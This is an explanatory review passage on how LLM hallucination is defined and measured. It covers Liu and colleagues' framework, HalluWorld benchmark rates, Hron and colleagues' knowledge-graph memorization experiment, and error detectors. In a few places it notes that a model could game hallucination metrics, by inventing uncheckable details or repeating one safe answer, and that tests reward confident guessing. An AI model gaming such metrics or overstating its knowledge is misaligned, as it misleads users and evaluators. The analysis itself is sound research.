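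Claims with the value "unknown" are a bigger gap, because only false claims make an output a hallucination. In another example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model has a Wikipedia page that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues mark the first two claims false and the population unknown, because nobody knows Freedonia's population within the fiction. This seems inconsistent, since the capital within the fiction might also be unknown, and the population claim is false by real-world standards. The output contains a false claim either way, so its label doesn't change, but if the model had given only the population, the label would depend on whether that claim was marked unknown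 or false.

They say an evaluator should generally mark such claims as unknown instead of assuming they are hallucinations, though some tests may need separate rules for them. This keeps true statements from being counted as hallucinations just because the reference omits them. However, it also excludes much of what earlier researchers counted, such as the correct election year that Maynez and colleagues labeled a hallucination. To reproduce that label, an evaluator has to treat whatever the article omits as false, which is called a closed-world rule. Without such a rule, a model could also lower its hallucination rate by inventing details that nobody can check.

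### Whether confidence matters more than the reference

On a rival view, hallucination is mainly a problem of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues trace much of hallucination to tests that reward guessing. Liu and colleagues agree that better calibration and more abstention would help, but argue that they can't correct a wrong picture of the world. Suppose a web agent's internal picture of a page is missing the Submit button. A well-calibrated agent may admit that it doesn't know how to finish the task, in which case it makes no false claim but still fails the task.

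This is a good argument that calibration isn't enough for a useful agent, but a weaker one about hallucination, because the cautious agent hasn't hallucinated by the paper's own definition. A model that abstained whenever it might be wrong would have a hallucination rate of zero, however little it knew.

Liu and colleagues' formal definition also conflicts with how they want to use the term. They want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, and exclude cases where a model is unsure but its training has led it to sound confident. Yet the formal condition tests only the output, so a wrong birthday counts whether the model had stored the wrong date or was guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate by overstating what it knows. The formal version is more workable, since an evaluator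 with only the text can't tell a false belief from a guess.

The definition that Kim and colleagues propose, under which only confident errors count, is harder to fit into the framework. They take a question with a known answer and put it to the model under a set of test conditions, made up of paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. If the answer to the original prompt is wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

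- semantic illusion, if the model answers correctly under at least one condition
- expressed uncertainty, if it never answers correctly but admits uncertainty at least once
- confabulation, if every answer is wrong and none admits uncertainty

Semantic illusions and confabulations are hallucinations, and expressed uncertainty is not. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answers "3 July" to the original prompt and gives wrong dates for every paraphrase, but replies "I don't know" once, when the instructions invite it to. Kim and colleagues would label the question as expressed uncertainty. Liu and colleagues would call the original answer a hallucination, because it contains a false claim. Kim and colleagues' label depends on how the model responds to other prompts, so no choice of W or P removes the disagreement.

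Kim and colleagues need a reference to decide which answers are correct, so they still have to specify W. They also have to specify the test conditions, because adding conditions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion. In their experiments, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. The framework's list of what a definition has to specify is therefore incomplete.

Liu and colleagues also answer two practical objections. The first is that retrieving documents should solve the problem. They reply that retrieval improves V, but the model can still misread the documents, and no document settles a question such as whether birds could fly if gravity doubled. The second is that a shared definition may not be useful when each task needs its own engineering. They reply that researchers can use the definition to predict where a remedy will carry over. For instance, retrieval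 should help with factual questions, where W consists of documents, but do little when W is the state of a running program. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

### Building the world

An evaluator who builds the world doesn't have to search for a complete W. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as the framework paper, takes this approach in three settings. The first has 839 questions about 33 levels of gridworlds, which are small game maps with doors, keys, fires and floods. The second has 350 questions about chess positions. The researchers started from puzzle positions and played random legal moves, 14 by default, so that models couldn't rely on familiar games. The third has 529 questions about recordings of a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, attempting 110 software tasks by typing commands into a terminal.

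There are five types of question. Perceptual questions are about something directly visible, and memory questions are about something the model has to track over several observations. Causal questions are about what an action leads to, such as which tiles a flood will have covered after a few more steps. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognizes that the evidence is insufficient, and compound questions require it to combine information from several places. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the answer can always be determined from the board.

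In the gridworlds and chess, a program computes the correct answers from the state of the game, so nobody has to judge them. The designers can also vary one component at a time. Some gridworld levels contain notice boards with false information, and the conflict policy is for the model to trust what it observes. In chess, the designers sometimes added a one-line code that described the position with two pieces swapped. This raised GPT-5.5's hallucination rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, even though the model could also see the correct board.

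These are some of the gridworld rates, as shares of the questions asked:

| Model | Overall | Causal | Memory | Perceptual | Compound | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 25.3% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 20.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 47.4% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 29.0% | 17.2% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 0.5% |
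| GPT-5.4-mini | 21.5% | 22.2% | 26.6% | 19.8% | 24.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall rate of any model tested but got a quarter of the causal questions wrong. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better on those questions, although its overall rate was more than four times as high. The overall rate is an average over all the questions, so it depends on how many of each type the designers included. If the five types counted equally, the rate would be 6.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for Kimi K2.6 and 13.6% for GPT-4o, which would reverse the order of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o.

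On the terminal questions, GPT-5.5's overall rate was 5.9%, close to its gridworld rate. But it got only 0.9% of the causal questions wrong and 23.1% of the uncertainty questions, almost the reverse of its gridworld pattern. The rate also depended heavily on the set-up within the gridworlds. When Liu and colleagues questioned GPT-5.5 along recorded routes through the levels, it was wrong 27.4% of the time if the questions came up during the journey, and 40.7% if it saw the same states without that context. A single hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 would therefore mean little without a description of the test.

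Some comparisons between models are less reliable than the labels. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had about 16,000 tokens for those steps, while the other models had 256 tokens for the whole answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference explains part of the gap in the terminal results. The terminal labels are also less certain than the rest, because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers from the recordings and rated whether each question was answerable, so the labels could include its mistakes.

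It is also debatable whether all of these errors are hallucinations. The definition counts a wrong prediction of where a flood will spread, because it is a false claim about W, but many people would call it a reasoning mistake. In all three settings, the model also receives its evidence in the prompt, whereas a model that gives a wrong birthday has failed to produce a fact from its parameters. To label remembered facts with the same certainty as in these settings, researchers need to know exactly what was in the training data, which is easiest if they choose that data too.

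## Why one study kept only facts whose answers appear verbatim in the training data

In August 2024, Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept only facts whose answers appear verbatim in the training data. They point out that a wrong answer has at least three possible explanations: the model never saw the fact, saw it without memorizing it, or memorized a falsehood. Researchers rarely know enough about a model's training data to tell which one applies. The same explanations are possible for DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Kalai.

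The study counted only errors on facts whose correct answer appears verbatim in the training data, and used that same data as the standard of correctness. Asking only about facts in the data rules out missing facts as an explanation for errors. Using the data as the standard rules out memorized falsehoods, because repeating a false statement from the data counts as correct. Any remaining error means the model was trained on the right answer but failed to reproduce it.

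Such a test excludes facts missing from the training data, but the data may still contain falsehoods that the test can't detect. Hron and colleagues describe their case as one in which the correct answers, "and no wrong answers", appear verbatim in the training set. This is true by definition if "wrong" means "in conflict with the data", but if it means "false", it is true only if the data contain no factual mistakes.

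Failing to reproduce a fact is also slightly broader than failing to memorize it, because at temperature 1 a model may give a wrong date even when its probabilities favor the right one. Hron and colleagues also measured errors at temperature 0, where an error means that the model's probabilities favored a wrong answer. Their models were only pretrained, so rewards for guessing in later training can't explain any of the errors.

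Researchers could in principle leave the training data unchanged and trace each wrong answer to the examples that influenced it. Methods for this exist, but Hron and colleagues considered that applying them to a whole training set would take far too much computation. Even full access to an ordinary model's training data wouldn't be enough, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026), because the dataset is so large that it is hard to estimate how often any particular fact occurs.

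### Training on Google's knowledge graph

Hron and colleagues took their facts from a knowledge graph, a database of subject-predicate-object triplets that can be drawn as a network, with predicates as arrows linking subjects to objects. Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012, uses it for the boxes of facts beside search results, and says it holds over 500 billion facts about five billion people, places and things. The experiment used an extract of about 558 million triplets, roughly a tenth of a percent of that number, so "100% of the data" in its results means the whole extract, not all of Google's graph.

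The researchers turned each triplet into training text by putting a special marker before each of its three parts and joining them into one string. A string about the Beatles album *Abbey Road* would consist of a subject marker and "Abbey Road", a predicate marker and "track", and an object marker and "Come Together". The models learned to predict the next token of these strings, as other language models do with web pages. A model could process 256 tokens at once, enough for about 20 triplets of about 13 tokens each. In the test, the model received the subject and predicate with their markers and had to complete the object.

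A graph of this kind stores a fact once, however many ways there are to word it. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) explains the difference in describing an earlier Google project that built a database of facts automatically from the web. Systems that collect statements in the wording of the source may store both "Barack Obama, was born in, Honolulu" and "Obama, place of birth, Honolulu", while a system with a fixed set of predicates merges them into one fact.

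In Hron and colleagues' study, each triplet appeared exactly once per epoch, so the number of epochs equaled the number of times a model had been trained on each fact.

The triplet format makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to learn grammar or recognize different phrasings. But it also makes the task harder because most triplets are largely unrelated. For example, learning that "Come Together" is on *Abbey Road* doesn't help the model learn the release date of another band's album.

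Hron and colleagues trained models of five sizes, with 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, about 404 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens as lists of numbers. They trained every model from scratch, so the triplets were its only source of facts. The longest runs lasted 200 epochs on the smallest version of the data, 20 on the middle version and 2 on the full one. Even the largest model was much smaller than the leading models of the time, and they tried to compensate by using proportionally less data.

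### How they divided the facts

The experiment also involved detectors, which are models trained to recognize when a language model's answer is wrong. To test a detector fairly, the researchers needed facts that the language model had seen and the detector had not. They therefore divided the triplets into three sets:

| Set | Language models trained on it? | Detectors trained on it? | Triplets in the full set | Triplets in smaller samples |
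|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | yes | yes, except on the full version | 555,969,021 | 65,150,414 and 6,505,590 |
| Partially visible | yes | no | 1,606,058 | 159,502 |
| Invisible | no | no | 19,311 | none |

Hron and colleagues label the samples 10% and 1%, although for the fully visible set they are closer to 11.7% and 1.2% of the full number. The verbatim restriction covers the two sets that the language models trained on. It does not cover errors on the invisible set, since the models never saw those answers. The invisible set serves as a comparison, and the held-out triplets supply its correct answers.

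The researchers assigned whole subjects to a set at random, so everything about *Abbey Road* went into the same one. If they had assigned triplets individually, the training data might have contained a person's date of birth while the invisible set contained the same person's age. A model could then have worked out the supposedly unseen age. Dong and colleagues divided their triplets individually. Their system might have to judge whether Barack Obama is Sasha Obama's father after training on the fact that he is Malia's. This suited their purpose of filling gaps in a database where any fact might be missing. Software that predicts new facts from known ones would also have had nothing to work from if every fact about Obama were missing.

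Even when the facts are divided by subject, information about a fact in the invisible set can still appear in the training data. If a graph also stores the triplet (Come Together, album, Abbey Road), its subject is the song, so it could end up in the training data while the album's own entry is in the invisible set. This could make a few facts in the invisible set easier to answer than they should be, but it doesn't affect the sets the models trained on, where the answer was available anyway.

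To simplify evaluation, Hron and colleagues also removed every combination of subject and predicate with more than 20 objects; some had hundreds. This rule would remove the track list of the Beatles' White Album, which has 30 tracks, but keep the album's release date. It would also keep the track list of *Abbey Road*, which has 17 tracks. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about very long lists, such as all the recordings of a prolific musician, where a plausible guess is more likely to be right because there are many more correct answers.

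### The labeling rule

Let O(s, p) be the set of all objects that the graph lists for subject s and predicate p, and let ô be the object that the model generates. The rule is then:

ô is a hallucination if ô ∉ O(s, p)

The symbol ∉ means "is not a member of". O(s, p) is never empty in this experiment, so the rule can label every answer.

Dong and colleagues had already used a rule of this form to label candidate facts that their software extracted from the web. They compared each candidate with Freebase, then the largest open database of this kind. They labeled a candidate correct if its object was in O(s, p) and incorrect if O(s, p) contained only other objects. They discarded it if O(s, p) was empty. They called this the local closed-world assumption. They thought a full closed-world assumption was dangerous because 71% of the people in Freebase had no place of birth listed.

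The album *Abbey Road* shows how the rule works when the list has mistakes. Its original sleeve didn't list the last track, "Her Majesty". Suppose someone compiling a graph copied the 16 songs on the sleeve and mistakenly added "Yesterday", which is on a different album. O(Abbey Road, track) then has 17 members, including the false answer "Yesterday", and leaves out the true answer "Her Majesty".

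| Model's answer | In O(s, p)? | Really on the album? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here Comes the Sun" | yes | yes | not a hallucination |
| "Hey Jude" | no | no | hallucination |
| "Her Majesty" | no | yes | hallucination |
| "Yesterday" | yes | no | not a hallucination |

Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives one of the 16 songs on the sleeve 90% of the time, "Her Majesty" 5%, "Yesterday" 3% and "Hey Jude" 2%. Its hallucination rate on this question is 7%, because "Her Majesty" and "Hey Jude" aren't in the list. Its answers are false 5% of the time, because "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude" aren't on the album. Only "Hey Jude" counts toward both rates, even though the rates are similar.

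A model could also reduce its hallucination rate to zero by answering "Come Together" every time. To catch this, Hron and colleagues generated 16 answers for each subject and predicate and calculated recall, the share of the listed objects that came up at least once. A model that always answers "Come Together" would have a recall of 1 in 17, about 6%. But a model that chose evenly among all 17 listed songs would average only about 62%, because some of its 16 answers would be repeats. Recall is therefore more useful for comparing models with each other than for judging how far a model is from perfect.

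### True answers that the graph omits

Omissions like "Her Majesty" cause more mislabeling when the lists are less complete. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) attribute gaps in large databases of facts to incomplete or inaccessible sources, software that misses facts when reading them, and human editors' limited time. In one of their examples, an entry for Marie Curie lists her Polish citizenship but not her Russian or French one, and only 2 of her 37 awards. If that entry were in the graph, the labeling rule would mark the other 35 awards as hallucinations.

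Razniewski and colleagues call the assumption behind the rule the partial completeness assumption. They report that it works very well for predicates where each person has only one or a few values, such as birthplace, gender and nationality, though there are exceptions, such as Curie. Spouses are much harder, because a database that lists one husband may be missing an earlier one. For some predicates, such as hobbies, no complete list could exist. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether his hobbies also included going for walks or eating chocolate.

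Dong and colleagues tested the assumption against human judgment. They were worried about film casts, for instance, because Freebase often listed about five actors for a film when most films have 10 to 20. Human raters researched a sample of candidate facts covering ten predicates, and the team discarded the 305 that the raters couldn't settle. The researchers then took the probabilities that their software had assigned and asked how often a randomly chosen true fact ranked above a randomly chosen false one:

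| Labels used | Prediction from Freebase | Extraction from the web | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local closed-world assumption | 94.3% | 87.2% | 95.9% |
| Human raters | 84.3% | 85.2% | 86.9% |

They considered the drop fairly small and took it as indirect support for the assumption. But it doesn't seem small for the combined system, where the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 4.1% to 13.1%. The software that predicted facts from Freebase lost ten percentage points, while the software that read the web lost only two. One likely reason is that the first had learned from the same incomplete lists that supplied the labels, so it gave low probabilities to true facts that the lists omitted.

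The models in Hron and colleagues' experiment also learned from the graph that supplied their labels. This doesn't matter for measuring how much a model retained, because the graph is what it was supposed to retain, but it would bias the result as a measure of factual accuracy.

The graph's omissions probably caused few true answers to be labeled hallucinations in this experiment, because the models had no other source of facts. If the graph omits "Her Majesty" from the track list, a model trained only on the graph can produce it by inference from another triplet or by luck, but can't have learned it from a web page. Grading an ordinary chatbot against an incomplete graph is riskier, because its training data may well include the full track list many times. Dong and colleagues' software rated about 271 million facts from its combined sources as at least 90% likely to be true, and about a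 third of them weren't in Freebase.

### What the restriction gains

Keeping only these facts lets a program label millions of answers by lookup, without mistakes like those of Masimov and colleagues' checker. Knowing the cause of the errors matters more, because Hron and colleagues wanted to find out how hallucination depends on scale. A company's larger model may differ from its smaller one in training text, later training and number of parameters. If the larger one makes fewer errors, it may have seen more facts or retained more of what it saw. In this experiment, models of different sizes trained on the same triplets for the same number of epochs, so a difference in their errors on those triplets must come from how much they retained and could reproduce. The error rate is then a fairly direct measure of how much computation it takes to memorize a given body of facts.

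The restriction also avoids arguments about what is true. Dong and colleagues point out that some facts, such as who runs Google, are true only for a time. Eric Schmidt was chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and Larry Page held the post when they wrote. An evaluator who asks a chatbot for Google's chief executive has to decide which date the question refers to. The labeling rule removes the need for that decision by defining whichever names the graph lists as correct. This is acceptable in a study of memory but wouldn't help a user who wants to know who runs Google today.

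### What the restriction gives up

Hron and colleagues acknowledge that "some of our conclusions may not translate to other types of hallucinations". Some of these limits come from counting only verbatim facts. Others come from training on a graph, which they could have avoided, though doing so would have had drawbacks.

The experiment didn't use naturally worded questions, though it could have. The prompt was identical to the beginning of a string from the training data. A chatbot's users may phrase their questions in ways that don't match any training text, and a model may have stored a fact without being able to produce it in reply to a new phrasing. The experiment can't detect such failures.

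*The Future of Facts* controls which facts the model has been exposed to by inventing them, so the model can't have learned them anywhere else. Each fact is a triplet, such as one in which a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text expresses each triplet in several paraphrases, all ordinary sentences, and the test questions use formats that the model never encountered in training. Some ask for the cure, while others ask whether a proposed cure is the right one.

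The drawback is that invented medicines have no connection to anything real. Hron and colleagues chose a graph of real facts partly because its structure mirrors that of information in the world, and they hoped this would make their models' errors resemble those of ordinary models. That hope is reasonable, but a hallucination rate on the graph's own triplets can't confirm it.

Other researchers apply the same kind of control to models that have already had ordinary pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) divides a set of invented facts into three parts. It continues a model's pretraining on two of them, which then count as known, and withholds the third as unknown. The researchers then train the model on questions about the unknown facts and one of the known parts, mixed in different proportions, and test it on the other known part. This design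 can test whether later training on new facts damages the recall of old ones, which Hron and colleagues' design leaves out. But it treats a fact as known because the model trained on it, and Hron and colleagues set out to measure whether a model retains what it trained on.

The graph also lacks the repetition found in ordinary text. A celebrity's birthday may appear on thousands of pages and a private person's on one, whereas every triplet in this experiment appeared equally often. Hron and colleagues suspect that repetition helps ordinary models remember facts. Adding web text brings more mentions of familiar facts as well as new ones, but adding triplets brings only new facts to memorize, which raised the hallucination rate in the experiment.

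The experiment also involves little inference. Many of the facts have to be memorized, because a model couldn't work out a track name or a date of birth from anything else in the data. If the graph gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu, "Hawaii" is also true, and Dong and colleagues used geographical knowledge to accept such answers. A rule that accepts only listed objects would reject "Hawaii" unless the graph listed it as well. The answer wouldn't reproduce the training data, but few people would call it a hallucination. The experiment doesn't test more complex reasoning, such as predicting where a flood will spread.

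Requiring a verbatim answer for every question also excludes questions that have no answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) instead asks models about invented subjects, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination and the only good response is to decline. Success on one kind of test implies nothing about success on the other. A model could memorize every triplet in a graph and still invent birthplaces for people who don't exist. Hron and colleagues' models had little opportunity to learn to decline, because every string they trained on supplied an object.

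Finally, under this restriction the study does not check whether the training data are correct. Google compiles its graph from public sources, licensed data and information from content owners, and it corrects or removes some entries. If Google corrected an entry after researchers had extracted their triplets, the study would still count the old value as correct and the corrected value as a hallucination. The hallucination rate in this experiment therefore measures how often a model's answers depart from the training data, and it matches the rate of false answers only to the extent that the graph is accurate and complete.

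## Results for facts seen in training: model size, data size and detection of errors

None of Hron and colleagues' models reproduced its training facts perfectly. The lowest hallucination rates on seen facts were about 5% of answers at temperature 1 and about 1.5% at temperature 0, both from the largest model (1.61 billion parameters) after 200 epochs on the smallest sample (about 6.5 million triplets). On unseen facts, every model was wrong at least half the time. These results date from August 2024, and the models were small even then, so the percentages are poor estimates for commercial chatbots.

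At temperature 0, a model errs only if it gives the highest probability to a wrong token somewhere in the answer. This happened on about 1.5% of the questions, so those questions can account for at most 1.5 percentage points of the 5% error rate at temperature 1. The remaining errors, at least 70% of the total, came from random sampling on questions that the model got right at temperature 0.

### Model size, training length and amount of data

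With the data held fixed, larger models and longer training both reduced hallucinations on seen facts. Hron and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of model size and training length, instead of saving copies of one model at several points in a long run. They also adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, to suit the planned length. The models trained for one epoch had therefore completed their planned training, as had those trained for 200.

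The improvement wasn't perfectly smooth. On the 1% sample, the hallucination rates of the models with 113 million and about 404 million parameters rose at some points, although their average prediction error did not. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may partly explain the increases.

By contrast, increasing the training data from the 1% sample to the 10% sample raised both the hallucination rate and the average prediction error for a given model size and number of epochs. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to ordinary text, the error falls as the data grows.

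Hron and colleagues attribute this to the lack of repetition in the graph, where every added triplet is a new fact that the model has to store in the same number of parameters. A model trained for 20 epochs on either sample is trained on each fact 20 times, so the result isn't due to too few exposures per fact.

Too little repetition does become a problem if the amount of computation is fixed. The longest runs all took 520,000 training steps, whether they covered the 1% sample 200 times or the whole extract twice. A developer with a fixed budget who adds triplets therefore gives the model more to memorize and shows it each triplet fewer times.

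A higher hallucination rate doesn't mean the model learned fewer facts, though. Suppose one model gets 5% of 6.5 million facts wrong after training on the small sample, and another gets 30% of 65 million wrong after training on the large one. The first knows about 6.2 million facts and the second about 45 million. The second would do worse on any particular fact from the small sample, but it could answer many questions that the first had never been trained on. The rate rises partly because the researchers measure it against a longer list of facts.

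The equal frequency of the facts may also matter for the effect of model size. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studies errors in which a common fact crowds out a rarer one. Its models were also pretrained from scratch on synthetic data, but with some facts more common than others. The rate of these hallucinations rose with the logarithm of the common fact's relative popularity and with the logarithm of model size. This is compatible with Hron and colleagues' apparently opposite result, because each triplet in their knowledge graph appears once per epoch. That leaves little room for one fact to crowd out another, and most of the errors are failures to memorize.

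### Why 20 epochs were needed

Models of any size needed at least 20 epochs to get close to their lowest hallucination rate on seen facts. One epoch on the 1% sample took about 2,600 steps, so each step covered roughly 2,500 triplets. In a single epoch, each fact influences only one step, which it shares with about 2,500 other facts, and later steps adjust the same parameters for different facts.

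Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer another part of the explanation. They trained models to recall synthetic facts and found that performance plateaued before the models acquired precise knowledge. During the plateau, the models formed the circuits that support recall. If something similar happens with triplets, much of the early training goes into learning to look up facts at all. This is only a plausible link, because Hron and colleagues didn't examine their models' circuits.

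Ordinary text repeats widely mentioned facts within a single epoch, which is probably why developers can train for only one or a few epochs. The experiment more closely models facts that appear on only one page.

### The comparison with the Chinchilla rule

According to the paper's abstract, a hallucination rate of 5% or less on the training data requires a model "an order of magnitude" larger than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends, and so an order of magnitude more computation. Computation grows in proportion to model size here because the comparison holds the number of training tokens fixed.

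Hron and colleagues don't spell out how they counted the tokens, and this makes a large difference. At about 13 tokens per triplet, the 1% sample contains about 85 million tokens. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter then gives these recommended sizes:

| Tokens counted | Total | Recommended parameters | The 1.61-billion model is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| each triplet once | 85 million | 4 million | 380 |
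| 20 epochs | 1.7 billion | 85 million | 19 |
| 100 epochs | 8.5 billion | 425 million | 4 |
| 200 epochs | 17 billion | 850 million | 2 |

The paper's figure of "an order of magnitude" fits best at around 20 to 50 epochs. The run that reached 5% had 200 epochs, and its model was only about twice the recommended size if repeated tokens are counted, but hundreds of times that size if they aren't. Elsewhere the paper says that the models must be "several times larger", which is closer to the figure for 100 epochs.

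It isn't clear that the rule applies to any of these cases. Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from models that made about one pass through their text, and seeing a triplet for the two-hundredth time presumably teaches a model less than seeing a new one. The rule also concerns only average prediction error and doesn't give the compute needed to bring errors on rare facts below 5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rule is wrong, but it does show that following the rule leaves many facts unmemorized when each appears only once in the data, and that fixing this by training alone takes a lot of compute. Hron and colleagues suggest that letting a model look facts up might take less.

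### The cost to unseen facts

The hallucination rate was always higher on unseen facts than on seen ones, and the gap widened after several epochs. No model got below 50% on unseen facts, which supports the claim that many of the triplets have to be memorized. Some models came near 50%, presumably because many predicates have only a few common objects, so a model that has learned which ones are common can often guess correctly.

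On unseen facts, the hallucination rate eventually rose with more epochs, and it rose more steeply at temperature 0. This is overfitting, in which a model fits the details of its training examples at the expense of more general patterns. After a few epochs, a model may have learned which countries musicians usually come from. Hundreds of repetitions then push it to store details specific to each musician, which may distort its guesses about a new one.

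So the training that brings the hallucination rate on seen facts down to 5% also makes the model worse at guessing facts it never saw. This hardly matters if a developer wants the model to decline questions about those facts. It matters more if the same training also damages other abilities that depend on general patterns, and a test of completing triplets can't show whether it does. In a short commentary on the paper, researchers at Graphcore, a chip company, call it an open question how well the results carry over to messier training data.

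### Temperature, precision and recall

Lowering the temperature reduces hallucinations without further training, but it also reduces the variety of answers. Hron and colleagues measured this by comparing precision (1 minus the hallucination rate) with recall over 16 answers.

An invented example shows how the two move apart. Suppose a research paper has four authors, and a model asked for one of them gives their names with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12% and 3%, and a wrong name with a probability of 10%. If each name is a single token, the rates are:

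| Temperature | Hallucination rate | Precision | Average recall over 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 25% |

At temperature 0 the model repeats the first author 16 times, so it makes no errors but never names the other three. Hron and colleagues tested six temperatures between 0 and 1 on models trained on the 1% sample and found the same pattern, with precision highest at low temperatures and recall at high ones.

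This trade-off matters to someone who wants the whole list, but less to someone who asks once for one author, because the most likely name is then the best answer. The recall measure also favors high temperatures, since a model that gives the right birthday once in 16 attempts gets full credit for that fact, even if the other 15 dates are wrong.

### How the detectors worked

Because even very long training left some errors, Hron and colleagues tried to catch them with detectors. They concluded that hallucinations are harder to detect in larger language models.

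Each detector had one of two tasks. In the sentence task, it received the subject, the predicate and the finished object, and classified the whole answer as hallucinated or not. In the token task, it received the language model's internal representation of one token at a time and had to find the first hallucinated token. A token counted as hallucinated if the answer up to and including it no longer matched the beginning of any listed object. For example, suppose a model completes the subject *Abbey Road* and the predicate "track" with "Here Comes the Moon", and each word is one token. "Here", "Comes" and "the" are correct because "Here Comes the Sun" starts the same way, and "Moon" is the first hallucinated token. The researchers discarded any tokens after the first hallucinated one.

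The researchers also used two types of detector, both built from the language model that had produced the answers. A head detector adds a small output layer to the model and trains only that. A full detector starts from a copy of the model and adjusts all of its parameters. For each language model, the researchers generated five answers at temperature 1 to every combination of subject and predicate in its training data. They used 90% of the answers to train the detector, 5% to choose its settings and 5% to test it.

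In a preliminary test, the detector also made predictions before the language model had produced an answer. This took less computation but was less accurate than waiting for the finished answer.

Full detectors did better than head detectors. The two types contain almost the same network and differ mainly in how much of it the researchers trained, although the paper summarizes the result as larger detectors working better. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) varies the size of the network itself. Across seven models whose parameter counts span an eighteen-fold range, the detection score varied by only 2.3 percentage points, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 8 billion on the main test. This doesn't conflict with the first result, which concerns how much of a network to train.

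### How the frequency of errors affects detector scores

The simplest score for a detector is accuracy, the share of answers it judges correctly. Accuracy rose with the size of the language model, but Hron and colleagues point out that accuracy depends on how common errors are. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The rise in accuracy therefore need not contradict the claim that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

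They therefore relied on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUC-PR. Here, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A detector scores each answer and flags those above a threshold that the evaluator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but usually adds false alarms. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector.

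AUC-PR was highest for the smallest language models and lowest for the largest. Simple arithmetic shows that AUC-PR depends on the proportion of hallucinations in the test data. A caption in the paper wrongly says it doesn't, which is why Hron and colleagues treated the comparison between models as fair.

Let π be the share of answers that are wrong, r the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and f the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. Then:

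precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Take a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, and apply it to 1,000 answers from each of two language models:

| | Half of the answers wrong | 5% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 25 | 47.5 |
| Precision | 94% | 46% |
| Wrong answers missed | 100 | 10 |
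| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 17% | 1% |

The detector distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones equally well in both columns, but its precision falls by half. When there are fewer errors, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers it flags.

The same holds for the whole curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a detector with random scores has an AUC-PR equal to the share of positives (here, wrong answers). Its AUC-PR is therefore 0.5 when half the answers are wrong and 0.05 when 5% are.

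The usual alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which plots r against f. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing however rare errors are. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive formulas that show the difference:

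AUROC = 1 − E[f(t)]

AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − π) E[f(t) / q(t)]

Here E is the average over thresholds t set at the scores of the wrong answers, f(t) is the share of correct answers that score above t, and q(t) is the share of all answers that do. The share of wrong answers, π, appears only in the second formula, where it also affects q(t).

For example, suppose that a detector's false-alarm rate is always the ninth power of its recall (f = r⁹). Its AUROC is then 0.90 for any language model, but its AUC-PR is 0.92 for a model that gets half its answers wrong and 0.70 for one that gets 5% wrong. A researcher who looked only at AUC-PR would conclude that the second model's errors were much harder to detect, although the detector ranks wrong answers above correct ones equally often for both models.

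A later study, *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), reports both the AUC-PR and the share of wrong outputs for a detector tested on a small Phi-3 model with three sets of questions. The AUC-PR was 0.69, 0.74 and 0.63, and the share of wrong outputs was 65%, 69% and 49%. Random guessing would have an AUC-PR equal to the share of wrong outputs, so the detector beat it by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.14. The margin was largest on the third set, where the AUC-PR was lowest.

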